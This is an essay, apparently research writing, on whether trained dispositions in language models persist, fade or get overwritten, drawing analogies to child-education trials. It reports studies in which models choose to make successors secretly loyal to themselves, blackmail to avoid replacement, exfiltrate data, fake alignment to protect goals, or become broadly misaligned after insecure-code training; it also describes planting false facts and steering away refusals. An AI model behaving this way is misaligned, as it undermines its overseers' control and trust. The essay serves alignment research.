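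Evidence that use is moving towards longer sessions is more limited. Anthropic measured how long its programming assistant, Claude Code, works before handing control back to the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of these turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the rise continued steadily across new model releases, which suggests that users' habits were changing as well as the software. But the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable. A shift of this size would hardly affect an average over all turns.

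Anthropic attributes the stability to the product's fast growth, because newcomers give the assistant less freedom than experienced users do. The average may stay stable because old users attempt longer tasks while new users arrive with short ones, and the two changes offset each other. If growth slowed, the average could start to shift even if users' habits changed no faster than before.

### Lost or unexpressed?

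A disposition is lost if the model no longer shows it on the inputs where it once did. It is unexpressed if the model would still show it on those inputs but now rarely receives them. In the example, training produced a disposition to correct mistakes mainly in short chats. The model still has that disposition, but it appears less often because the model's use has changed.

*Engram neurons*, a review of how groups of brain cells store memories, makes a similar distinction between memories that are no longer available, because the stored trace has gone, and memories that are not currently accessible. People retrieve a memory more easily when the cues around them match those present when they formed it, much as a trained behaviour appears most reliably on inputs that resemble the training examples, though the mechanisms may differ. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*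 argues that failures of access explain more of forgetting than the standard view allows. If that is right, some human forgetting is closer to what happens in a model with fixed weights than the word "forgetting" suggests, because the memory is still stored.

Xu, Prat and colleagues (2025), in *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting*, conclude the opposite, that stored memories degrade. They estimated how fast 33 students forgot Swahili words and predicted these rates from earlier scans of the students' brains at rest. The predictions correlated with the estimates at 0.77. The team infers degradation because the predictions relied on connections it associates with maintaining memories, and not on those it associates with controlled recall. The sample is small, and the conclusion depends on whether the team correctly identified what each brain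 network does.

With a frozen model, a tester can rerun the original test on both copies instead of inferring the answer from brain scans. The rerun would use the same inputs, in the same proportions, and the same scoring. In the example, the result would again be 26 points, apart from noise. A result of 18 would mean that something other than users' inputs had changed, such as the weights after an update. The tester could then score recent conversations separately by type. Gaps of 30 and 10 points would show that the new proportions explain the whole decline.

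This check is much harder with people, because a child who takes the same test a year later has had a year of lessons and may remember some of the questions. But a developer who ran only the original test on a model could keep reporting an effect that most users no longer experienced, because the test would still give 26 points however far use moved away from short chats.

### Does the difference matter to users?

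People who rely on a model have reason to care about its behaviour, but not its weights. If a company chose the model because it would point out errors, the benefit it gets has fallen from 26 points to 18. More mistakes go uncorrected, and the company doesn't benefit from how much better the model would do in conversations its staff no longer have. Research on people seems to support this complaint, since an effect on children's behaviour counts as faded when the measured difference shrinks, whether or not the children could still behave as the programme taught them.

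This is correct for the outcome the company cares about, and the 8 points are a real loss. Bailey and colleagues discuss a similar case, a programme that permanently improves children's decoding, the ability to turn letters into sounds. Decoding explains much of how well six-year-olds understand a text, but far less by age 15, when knowledge of language matters more. The programme's effect on reading comprehension would therefore shrink even if its effect on decoding never did. They consider both the persistence and the fade-out real, and think that which matters more depends on what each skill does for the child's later life. Likewise, the model's 18 points in actual use and its 26 on the original test are both real.

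The distinction still matters to the company for predicting what will happen next. Forgetting depends roughly on how much time has passed, so someone who knows the curve can predict next month's loss. A shift in use follows no such curve. The effect could stay at 26 points for three years, then fall to 18 in a week if the company moved all its staff to a new tool. It could return to 26 just as quickly, without retraining, if the staff moved back.

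The remedy also differs. A person who has forgotten a list can study it again and will learn it faster the second time. More of the original training on short chats might do little for the model, which already behaves as intended in them. The developer would have to improve its behaviour in long sessions. OpenAI did something similar after acknowledging the problem with long conversations. It built a new test from difficult long conversations, and by its own estimate in October 2025, its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on them.

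In a parallel case from medicine, Xu and colleagues point out that if Alzheimer's disease destroys stored memories, drugs that clear harmful protein deposits from the brain could halt the disease but would not bring the memories back. If the memories are intact but inaccessible, patients might recover some of them, so a doctor would want to know which is true even though the patient cannot remember in either case.

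It could be dangerous to mistake a change in how a model is used for the fading of a harmful disposition. Suppose a model flatters people who show it their poems but gives sound advice on spreadsheets. If its users start bringing it spreadsheets instead of poems, complaints about flattery will dwindle, and the developer may conclude that the habit has worn off. But the weights have not changed, so the model will still flatter the next person who shows it a poem.

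## Do untreated models catch up as untreated people do?

If training stops after the treatment, an untreated copy of a model cannot catch up with the treated one. But developers usually keep training a model after trying to improve its character. For example, a model trained on documents about honest AI systems during midtraining still goes through post-training. If post-training would have made the model honest anyway, an untreated copy will end up just as honest, and the gap between the copies will close much as it does between treated and untreated children.

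### Catch-up in Building Blocks

The Building Blocks trial shows untreated pupils catching up. Researchers randomly assigned 30 elementary schools in low-income parts of Buffalo and Boston either to use the preschool mathematics curriculum or not, and followed 834 pupils. Bailey and colleagues report that the treated pupils were 0.63 SD ahead at the end of preschool. Two years later, at the end of first grade, they were roughly 0.25 SD ahead, about 40% of the original lead, and by fourth grade the lead was almost gone.

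Scores from different ages were on a single scale, so they show each group's progress separately. Both groups kept learning mathematics through kindergarten and first grade, but the untreated pupils learned faster.

Many researchers in early education find this reassuring, because the treated children haven't forgotten how to count and the untreated children have now learned the material too. Bailey, Watts and Hart reply that when the untreated children catch up, the treated children have only the skills they would have had without the programme. Many programmes also exist to help children who lag behind better-off classmates, and after this kind of catch-up both groups still lag behind those classmates.

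Bailey, Watts and Hart agree that making children better off for a while is good in itself. This is a weaker reason to treat a model, because a child lives through the preschool year, while hardly anyone uses a model halfway through its training. If an untreated copy behaves just as well by launch, users have gained nothing from the treatment.

The developer may not mind if the untreated copy catches up. If both copies are honest enough at launch, the developer has only wasted some money on the treatment. But for the children, the level at which the two groups meet is part of the problem. So to judge catch-up between models, we need to know how well each copy behaves as well as the gap between them.

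### Comparing two copies of one model

A branch comparison can supply both. In its full form, it has five steps:

1. Researchers save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at some point in training, and duplicate it.
2. They train one duplicate on the treatment, such as documents about honest AI systems, and the other on the same amount of unrelated text.
3. They test both on the same questions.
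4. They give both the same further training.
5. They repeat the test, with the same questions and scoring.

The change in the gap then has two parts:

shrinkage of the gap = improvement of the untreated copy + decline of the treated copy

If the treated copy also improves, its decline is negative. In Building Blocks, the treated pupils improved up to first grade, but the untreated pupils improved more, so catch-up accounts for all of the shrinkage in the gap between them over that period.

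Two copies of a checkpoint are identical until the treatment starts, while randomized groups of people are alike only on average. The untreated copy is therefore a cleaner counterfactual than any trial with people offers. Trials with people also have problems that copies avoid, such as participants dropping out, picking up the lessons from a treated friend or getting extra help from a worried parent. Researchers can give both copies exactly the same later training, and neither retains anything from being tested.

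But a school trial averages over hundreds of children, while a branch comparison often has a single model on each side. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so a second run might give a somewhat different gap. A branch comparison can therefore measure a treatment's effect on one model quite precisely and still predict its effect on another poorly.

### Untreated models caught up only partly

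Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give the fullest figures for both copies in *Alignment Pretraining*. They studied models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The treatment was a set of synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

The team tested the models with questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad action.

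All the models then had the same post-training, first SFT on about two million conversations and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to train a model to favour the better one. The table gives misalignment rates before and after post-training. The last two columns differ only in the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context.

| Model | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with "You are an AI assistant" |
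|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 45% | 35% | 41% |
| Treated throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Treated in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 20% |

The model treated only in midtraining started from the same pretraining checkpoint as the untreated model, so comparing the two is a true branch comparison. Without a system prompt, the treated model's lead fell from 39 points to 11, which means 28% of it persisted. Of the 28 points lost, 10 came from the untreated model improving and 18 from the treated model declining. The model treated throughout kept 61% of its lead, and most of what it lost came from the untreated model catching up.

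These persistence rates depend heavily on the prompt. Before post-training, every version of the test told the model that it was an AI, so the last column is arguably the fairer comparison. In that column, the untreated model improved by only 4 points, and the persistence rates rise to 54% for treatment in midtraining and 81% for treatment throughout. In either comparison, the untreated model caught up a little but remained far more misaligned than the model treated throughout.

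The results were similar on questions from a textbook, for which the team had written no documents. Without a system prompt, the untreated model improved from 40% to 29%, while the model treated in midtraining worsened from 4% to 22%. The team could not afford to train several models per condition, so the variation between runs is unknown.

One likely reason for the limited catch-up is that post-training mostly taught something other than what was tested, as if untreated children had studied geography for a year and then taken a mathematics test. The safety examples in post-training dealt with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power.

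A model can evidently reach a low rate without being trained on these documents. OLMo 3, a public model of similar size, scored 15% without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues copied most of its post-training recipe, so the safety examples can't explain why it did so much better than their untreated model. OLMo 3 also had different pretraining and an additional stage of RL, and either might explain the difference.

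On personality tests, the untreated model seems to have caught up more fully. Before post-training, the treated model scored lower than the untreated one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Post-training generally lowered such scores and removed most of the differences between models. Ordinary post-training aims to produce a pleasant assistant, so it may have taught the untreated model much of what the documents had taught the treated one.

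Tice and colleagues also trained models on documents in which AI systems behave badly. After midtraining on these documents, the treated model had a misalignment rate of 67%, against 45% for the untreated model. Post-training reduced these rates to 45% and 35%. The gap narrowed from 22 points to 10 because the treated model improved more, not because the untreated model caught up. Catch-up would have required the untreated model to become more misaligned, as might happen if later training rewarded cheating.

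The model trained on bad documents throughout pretraining started at 51% and finished at 27%, a better final result than the untreated model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

Earlier research had suggested that models might revert to the tendencies they learned in pretraining. The team also tested this by training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had after post-training, so the untreated model got no closer to the treated one. This was a mild test, because the extra training contained nothing about how an AI should behave and much of it repeated material from earlier stages.

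Tice and colleagues argue that the treatment could be worthwhile even if untreated models caught up completely. A model that enters post-training with poor dispositions might pick up a goal that its developers don't want, then behave well during training only to protect that goal. Better initial dispositions could prevent this, though the benefit might not show up in final test scores. Tice and colleagues did not test this idea, and their models were too weak for that kind of deception.

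### What does later training teach?

Catch-up should be greatest for behaviour that later training demonstrates directly. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. A seven-clause charter determines which crew should get each voyage. The treated copies of the model were midtrained on text about the charter, and the untreated copies on unrelated text. Both then had the same fine-tuning on correct assignments, which demonstrated only five of the seven clauses.

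Both copies learned to follow the five demonstrated clauses fully. On the other two, the treated copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 53% of the time and the untreated copy 19%. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The untreated copies therefore caught up only on the clauses demonstrated in their later training. These results are from the end of training, so they don't measure how long the remaining difference persists.

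Two copies of a model can behave in opposite ways even after training on the same examples. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues gave one copy texts about dispatchers who follow the charter and the other texts about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on the same examples, in which the two motives always led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. Both motives fitted the shared examples, so neither copy had to change to match them.

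*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) reports the same kind of result for a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on text about different specs.

Catch-up also depends on which stages of training remain when the treatment ends. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values that models expressed during post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

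SFT changed these stances quickly and substantially, even with datasets that weren't meant to teach values. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised neutral answers by 1 point and supportive ones by 15.

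The next stage, preference optimisation (which includes DPO), changed the models' stances much less on two popular datasets. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems too strong for some topics, since one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. They found that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually expressed similar values and differed mainly in style. When they wrote new pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO changed the models' stances substantially. Another method, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, still had almost no effect.

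These results suggest that an untreated copy has more chance to catch up if the treatment comes before SFT. After SFT, standard preference data may contain too little about values to teach the untreated copy what it missed. This is an inference, because Bhatia and colleagues did not compare treated and untreated copies in this way. They also did not study pretraining, so their finding that SFT sets a model's values does not show that SFT erases differences from earlier stages.

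### Catch-up or an easy test?

Two copies can score the same because the test is too easy to reveal a difference between them. Suppose both admit their mistakes in 98% of simple cases, but in difficult cases the treated copy does so 80% of the time and the untreated copy 50%. A tester who used only simple cases would wrongly conclude that the untreated copy had caught up. Building Blocks doesn't have this problem, at least up to first grade, because both groups' scores were still rising.

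In the charter experiment, both copies scored perfectly on the five demonstrated clauses. The untreated copy did learn those clauses, so the result is more than a flaw in the test. But perfect scores can't show which copy would keep following the clauses under pressure. Baines and colleagues applied such pressure by raising the price of the crew that the charter required. Copies that had read about the charter kept choosing that crew as its price rose, provided their fine-tuning contained no examples that favoured profit. Running a test like this on both copies could reveal a difference that the ordinary test misses.

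Ceilings also complicate the results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The company trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, on some of the good documents from Tice and colleagues. It trained a second copy on the bad documents and a third on neither. All three then had the same SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

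On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies still ranked in the expected order. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, but all three copies also scored much higher, which left less room for a gap. The smaller gaps are therefore weak evidence of catch-up.

The differences mostly disappeared on tests that were less like the documents. The copies trained on good and bad documents did about equally well on five of seven chat tests. Of the other two, the copy trained on good documents did better on a test of whether the model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the copy trained on bad documents did better on the other. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

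OpenAI attributes the lack of difference on these tests to the larger effect of RL. Scores improved during RL on every chat test except blackmail, although the training was not meant to make the models safe. An untreated copy could therefore catch up without being trained in the behaviour tested.

To establish that the untreated copy caught up during RL, OpenAI would have to show that the copies differed on these same tests before RL. If the midtraining documents never affected how a model behaves as an agent, there was no gap to close. OpenAI writes that the effect "fades away" on tests less like the documents, but this describes a failure to transfer from one kind of test to another, not fading over time.

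On the chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents both behaved at least as well as the copy trained on no documents. Training on text about AI safety may have helped whether the AI systems in it behaved well or badly. The good documents look useful compared with no documents, but compared with bad ones, their good examples seem to have added little on most of these tests.

### When early success leads to less help

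The effects of interventions on children may also fade because parents and schools do less for a child who seems to be doing well. This is one of the two explanations that Dietrichson and colleagues could not rule out. Similarly, if a model scores well after midtraining, its developer might cut the safety examples from post-training to save money or to stop the model from refusing harmless requests. The untreated copy would get all of those examples and might catch up.

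This is conjecture, since nobody seems to have documented a developer doing it. Tice and colleagues recommend their method as a complement to post-training, and Baines and colleagues warn against relying on midtraining to make up for gaps in later training stages.

A good score after midtraining would also be a poor reason to cut back. In Tice and colleagues' branch comparison, the treated model's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 24% during post-training that included safety examples, though those examples did not target the risks in the test. A developer could not have predicted this rise from the 6% alone.

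A branch comparison could not detect such a cutback, because it gives both copies the same later training. A trial with children, by contrast, measures the combined effect of a programme and of how parents and teachers respond to it. Researchers could measure the same thing for a model by giving the two copies to separate teams and letting each team decide from test results how much more safety training its copy needs. If the team with the better-scoring copy stopped early, the two finished models might behave alike. The treatment would then have reduced the amount of safety training without making the finished model any safer.

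## Does later training overwrite an earlier disposition?

Someone who learns a new phone number may struggle to recall the old one because the new memory interferes with it. Similar interference might affect a model whose developer continues to train it, though it cannot affect a model whose weights are frozen.

Forgetting of any kind seems to cause only a small part of fade-out in young children. In *The Roles of Transfer of Learning and Forgetting*, Kang, Duncan and colleagues (2018) studied pupils in the year after an early mathematics programme. Pupils who had taken the programme forgot more than those who had not, perhaps because they had more to forget. But forgetting accounted for only about a quarter of the fade-out, and most of the rest came from the other pupils catching up.

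Kang and colleagues also estimated transfer, in which earlier learning helps with later learning. Transfer offset a loss equal to about a tenth of the effect at the end of the programme, or a quarter of the effect a year later, though it was too small to distinguish from chance. These fractions imply that roughly 40% of the effect remained after a year. Forgetting removed about 15% of the original effect, catch-up removed about 55%, and transfer added back about 10%.

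Forgetting and transfer often happen together. Bailey and colleagues point out that people learning a language forget many of the words they recently learned while using what they already know to conjugate new verbs. Further training can also have both effects on a model, where we can follow the mechanism step by step.

### How new training damages old behaviour

During training, software measures how badly a model does on some examples, a number called the loss. It then works out the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of each weight's influence on the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

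new weights = old weights − step size × gradient on the new examples

Nothing in this formula refers to the old behaviour. But the old behaviour depends on the same weights, so its own loss changes as well, by approximately

change in old loss ≈ −step size × (old gradient · new gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the total is positive, the new training also improves the old behaviour, which is a model's version of transfer; if it is negative, the new training damages the old behaviour, which is interference. If the two behaviours rely on different weights, the total is close to zero and the old behaviour changes little. The approximation holds for small steps. Once a model has learned a behaviour as well as it can, the gradient for that behaviour is close to zero, and larger changes to the weights behind it will tend to harm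 it.

A made-up model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. On the old task, the model's output is a + b, and the right answer is 1. Training starts with both weights at zero and raises each to 0.5. On the new task, the output is a alone, and the right answer is also 1. Training on the new task raises a to 1 and leaves b at 0.5, because b doesn't affect the new output. The model's output on the old task is now 1.5 instead of 1.

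The model could have done both tasks with a = 1 and b = 0. Training did not reach that solution because the new examples gave no reason to lower b. If the developer had mixed some old examples in with the new ones, training would have found the solution that suits both. Real models have billions of weights and much more room for several behaviours, but later training can still overwrite earlier behaviour in them. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

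Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, provide evidence that new training damages old learning by changing the weights that store it. They planted false claims, such as that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5, in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Every edit worked at first. They then trained the edited models on unrelated material, such as web pages or film reviews, after removing anything connected with the planted claims.

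The planted facts generally survived this training less well than facts learned in pretraining. Editing had already cut the model's recall of a set of pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, but further training barely changed that figure. Retention of the planted facts varied widely with the editing method and the later task. One possible reason the pretrained facts survived better is that pretraining presents a fact many times in many forms, so more of the model comes to support it.

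GPT-2 XL processes text in 48 successive layers, each with its own weights. Some of the editing methods change only one layer, so Wen and Zhang could test where the damage comes from. When they edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers after the 40th, the planted facts survived as well as the pretrained ones. When they edited layer 10 and then trained only five neighbouring layers at a time, the planted facts survived worst if the five were centred on layer 10. Which five layers they trained made little difference to the pretrained facts.

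A planted fact is much narrower than a disposition such as honesty, and developers don't normally use the editing methods to shape a model's character. Researchers have to train a disposition into a model and then keep training the model to learn whether ordinary training weakens the disposition.

### Washing out a trained philosophy

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, did this with models from *Model Spec Midtraining*. Li and colleagues' method first trains a model on synthetic documents about a model spec, then fine-tunes it on example responses that follow the spec. Here the model was Qwen3-32B and the spec was a philosophy of impermanence. Anthropic's Claude wrote the example responses, which applied the philosophy to a wide range of questions.

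The philosophy should make a model less inclined to act in its own interest. De la Fuente and Conmy measured this with simulated scenarios in which a model might commit murder or exfiltrate data (copy it out without permission), and averaged the two rates. Untreated Qwen misbehaved in roughly 40% to 46% of cases. Li and colleagues had released two treated versions, one with SFT alone and one with midtraining before SFT. In one evaluation, the SFT-only version misbehaved in 12.3% of cases and the midtrained version in 4.3%.

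Untreated Qwen scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, but the version with SFT alone scored 46%. De la Fuente and Conmy think the score fell because the SFT used another model's reasoning, which can push a model into an unfamiliar style. A developer would have good reason to repair such damage with more training, which could unintentionally erode the philosophy.

To see whether this would happen, they gave both treated versions the same further SFT on everyday requests unrelated to the philosophy, with Qwen's own answers. They use "wash-out" to mean the erosion of a trained behaviour by later training like this. During this training, both versions got better at the science questions and misbehaved more often. At its worst point, the version with SFT alone had lost 88% of the treatment's effect, while the midtrained version had lost 39%.

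These losses correspond to persistence rates of 12% and 61%. If the treatment had cut misbehaviour from 45% to 10% in both versions, the rate would have climbed back to about 41% in the version with SFT alone and about 24% in the midtrained one.

Each curve comes from a single training run, so part of the gap between 88% and 39% may be luck, and de la Fuente and Conmy treat the figures as evidence of the effect's direction rather than as precise estimates. Picking the worst point on each curve also tends to exaggerate the loss, because chance makes some points look worse than they are.

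The measurements could also shift for reasons unrelated to training. An apparent gap of 8 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers tested both in the same session. An earlier grading model, GPT-4.1, had counted about twice as many murders as it should have, and it overcounted more for some models than for others. The researchers replaced the grader and compared models within a session where they could.

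The experiment is also not quite a full branch comparison, because the percentages measure how far each treated version moved back towards the original Qwen, rather than towards a copy of Qwen given the same later training. This probably matters little, because training Qwen on its own answers should hardly change it.

But the same fact suggests that the later training was less neutral than it looks. Although Qwen's answers to everyday requests contain nothing about impermanence, they are examples of how Qwen ordinarily thinks and writes. Training a treated model on them may teach it to respond like the untreated model, even in situations the examples don't cover.

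### The same examples, earlier or later

Training on Qwen's own answers doesn't always erode the philosophy. De la Fuente and Conmy also ran a version of the SFT with 2,956 of these answers shuffled among 9,963 of Claude's, so Qwen's made up about 23% of the examples from the start. Mixing in such material to protect what a model can already do is called replay.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | Science questions correct | Misbehaviour |
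|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's examples only | 48% | 2–3% |
| Claude's examples mixed with Qwen's own answers | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's examples first, Qwen's own answers afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Both orders restored the model's ability to answer the science questions. When Qwen's answers came from the start, the model also kept the philosophy, and this held across three training runs. When they came afterwards, it misbehaved about as often as a model that had never had the treatment. That last result comes from a separate, earlier run, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. (The 41% averages a murder rate of 35% with an exfiltration rate of 47%, but an appendix gives the murder rate as 48%.)

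The two-weight model suggests why order matters so much. When the examples are mixed, any step that damages the philosophy raises the loss on Claude's examples, and the next steps correct it. Training can then settle on weights that fit both sets of examples. If the model trains on Qwen's answers later, by themselves, the loss doesn't measure the philosophy, and the model can lose it without any correction.

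As a check, de la Fuente and Conmy had another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet, answer the same everyday requests and mixed in those answers instead. Misbehaviour stayed near zero, but the trained model got only 39% of the science questions right. In this single run, everyday requests alone were not enough to repair its reasoning, and the answers apparently also had to be close to Qwen's own.

To save money, developers often train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. When an adapter held the philosophy, training that adapter further eroded the philosophy more than training a fresh adapter or the whole model at a low learning rate (a small step size). This fits what Wen and Zhang found about layers, since the most damage again came from training the weights that had carried the behaviour. Most of these curves are also single runs.

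### Is there a pull back to pretraining?

If stable traits pull people back after an intervention, a shy child may become more outgoing during a drama course and then gradually become shy again. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues propose a similar effect in language models, which they call elasticity. It combines resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, its tendency to return to that behaviour faster the more thoroughly developers have trained it away.

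Their argument starts from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also store it compactly, because predictable words take up little space. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives the measure they use:

compression rate = H(D) ÷ Hₚ(D)

H(D), the entropy of a dataset D, is the smallest average number of bits per token needed to store it. Hₚ(D), the cross-entropy, is the average number needed when using this particular model. If the minimum is 2 bits per token and the model takes 2.5, the compression rate is 2/2.5, or 0.8. A model that fitted the data perfectly would score 1.

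Pretraining uses vastly more text than the later training meant to make a model helpful and safe, known as alignment training. Ji and colleagues argue that a disturbance therefore affects the two unequally:

change in fit to alignment data ÷ change in fit to pretraining data ≈ amount of pretraining data ÷ amount of alignment data

The ratio on the left compares the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction. If a developer used 1,000 times as much text for pretraining as for alignment, a little further training could disturb the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

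The derivation treats pretraining, alignment and later data as one collection that a model compresses together, with each part's influence proportional to its size. It also assumes that a few patterns make up much of each dataset and many rare patterns make up the rest. But developers train in stages, with different methods and step sizes, and the last examples in training can have an influence far out of proportion to their number. The formula may therefore describe a real tendency without predicting its size.

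Ji and colleagues report finding the predicted pattern in experiments with several models. Models with more alignment training started out behaving better but got worse faster when the team then trained them on examples of the opposite behaviour. Larger models declined faster at first and more slowly later.

A faster decline does not always mean a lower persistence rate. Suppose alignment training improves one model by 40 points and another by 20, and a hundred steps of contrary training undo half of each gain. The first model falls by 20 points and the second by 10, but both have a persistence rate of 50%. To show rebound, a study has to find that a smaller share of the larger gain survives, or that the better-trained model ends up behaving worse than the other.

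In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained their finished models further on multiple-choice questions and programming, and saw no sign of elasticity. This counts against the idea that any further training lets a model drift back. It is weaker evidence about rebound, which Ji and colleagues describe as a response to training in the opposite direction, because the extra text did not push the models towards bad behaviour.

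The wash-out experiment with Qwen doesn't settle the question either. The midtrained version misbehaved less at the start and then lost a smaller share of its improvement, whereas on a simple reading of rebound, the better-behaved model should revert faster. But midtraining had also added many documents about the philosophy, and under Ji and colleagues' theory, the effects of training on more data should be harder to undo. Because the theory could explain either result, this kind of comparison can't test it without a clearer way to measure how deeply a model has learned something.

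Trained dispositions also resemble human traits less closely than the word "elasticity" suggests. A child's shyness can persist between drama lessons and reassert itself without any new instruction, but a model's weights don't change between training runs. If a model returns to its old behaviour, further training must have caused the change, so the content of that training is the obvious place to look for an explanation.

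### What the later training rewards

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, compared how two opposite kinds of change, one that removed a behaviour and one that strengthened another, survived ordinary further training. They worked with five models of 3 to 14 billion weights. They made the changes by steering, which acts on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. The average activations on prompts that elicit a behaviour differ from those on prompts that don't, and the difference gives a direction associated with the behaviour. To remove the behaviour, they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce activity in that direction:

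W′ = W − d dᵀ W

Here W is a table of weights, d is the direction (scaled to length 1), and d dᵀ W is the part of W that contributes to activity along d. In some models they subtracted only a fraction of this part. To strengthen a behaviour, they added a multiple of this part.

They used this method to stop the models from refusing harmful requests and, separately, to make their answers shorter. They then trained the altered models further, using either SFT on a general dataset in which about 0.1% of the examples were refusals, or RL from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate model scores each response much as people would. The table shows averages across the five models. A dash marks a combination without a published control result.

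| | Before further training | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests, altered models | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Refusals of harmful requests, unaltered models | 90% | 94% | – |
| Length of brief answers in tokens, altered models | 61 | 69 | 59 |
| Length of brief answers in tokens, unaltered models | 108 | – | 96 |

SFT brought back most of the refusals. Glass and colleagues put the average loss of the steering effect at 69% after SFT, but only 2% after RLHF. They compare each altered model with the original model before any further training. In a branch comparison, which instead uses unaltered models given the same SFT, the gap fell from 84 to 33 points, a persistence rate of 39%. The unaltered models moved slightly away from the altered ones, so the narrowing came entirely from changes in the altered models.

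The results for brevity under RLHF look different in a branch comparison. The altered models' answers did not get any longer, and Glass and colleagues count the effect as fully preserved. But the unaltered models' answers became shorter without steering. That change alone narrowed the gap from 47 tokens to about 36, so roughly 77% of it persisted. A study without unaltered copies would have missed the decline.

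Glass and colleagues conclude that a steered behaviour erodes to the extent that later training works against it. The SFT data contained refusals, which directly reward refusing, but very little that rewarded long answers. On average, 73% of the brevity effect survived SFT, compared with 31% of the effect on refusals. RLHF also penalised harmful answers, but much less directly, and it left the steering intact. Another reason may be that a model that almost never refuses gives RL few refusals to reward.

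After SFT, three of the five models kept all of their brevity or became briefer. Qwen3-14B lost most of the effect, though this was only about 10 tokens because its answers were already short. SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original answer length, even though its training data contained little to encourage long answers. A general pull towards earlier behaviour might explain SOLAR's result, but it wouldn't explain why three models stayed brief.

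The study also did not vary the number of refusals in the data, so it doesn't show how many are needed to undo a given amount of steering. Because SFT and RLHF used different datasets, Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference in their results to the training method.

Training restored most of the refusals, but it never reversed more than 0.8% of the weight edit that had removed them in any run. It did change the weights along the steering direction, but in a pattern almost unrelated to the original one. The models must have begun to refuse through some other mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify.

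"Overwriting" therefore covers two processes. In the experiments with planted facts, changing the edited layers did the most damage, as one would expect if new training destroys what the old training put there. In the steering experiments, the old change stayed in place and new learning bypassed it. A developer who inspected only the weights of a steered model would find the edit intact and might wrongly conclude that the model still behaved as intended, so they would have to test its behaviour to be safe.

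### Bad dispositions can fade too

Removing a model's refusals makes it more dangerous, so the SFT in that study happened to undo a harmful change. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) deliberately undid another harmful change, emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in narrow training unexpectedly spreads to unrelated situations. For example, GPT-4o trained on computer code with hidden security flaws also starts to give malicious answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly.

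Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then retrained it on good examples. They tested it with 44 questions likely to bring out malicious answers. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples in each step, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. (They give the total as 120 examples, but 35 × 4 is 140.) The same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

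These figures make the repair look more complete than it was. On a wider set of tests, every kind of bad behaviour became less common, but after 180 steps some were still above their original level. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on data from another field mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while training on data from the original field does more to undo its source.

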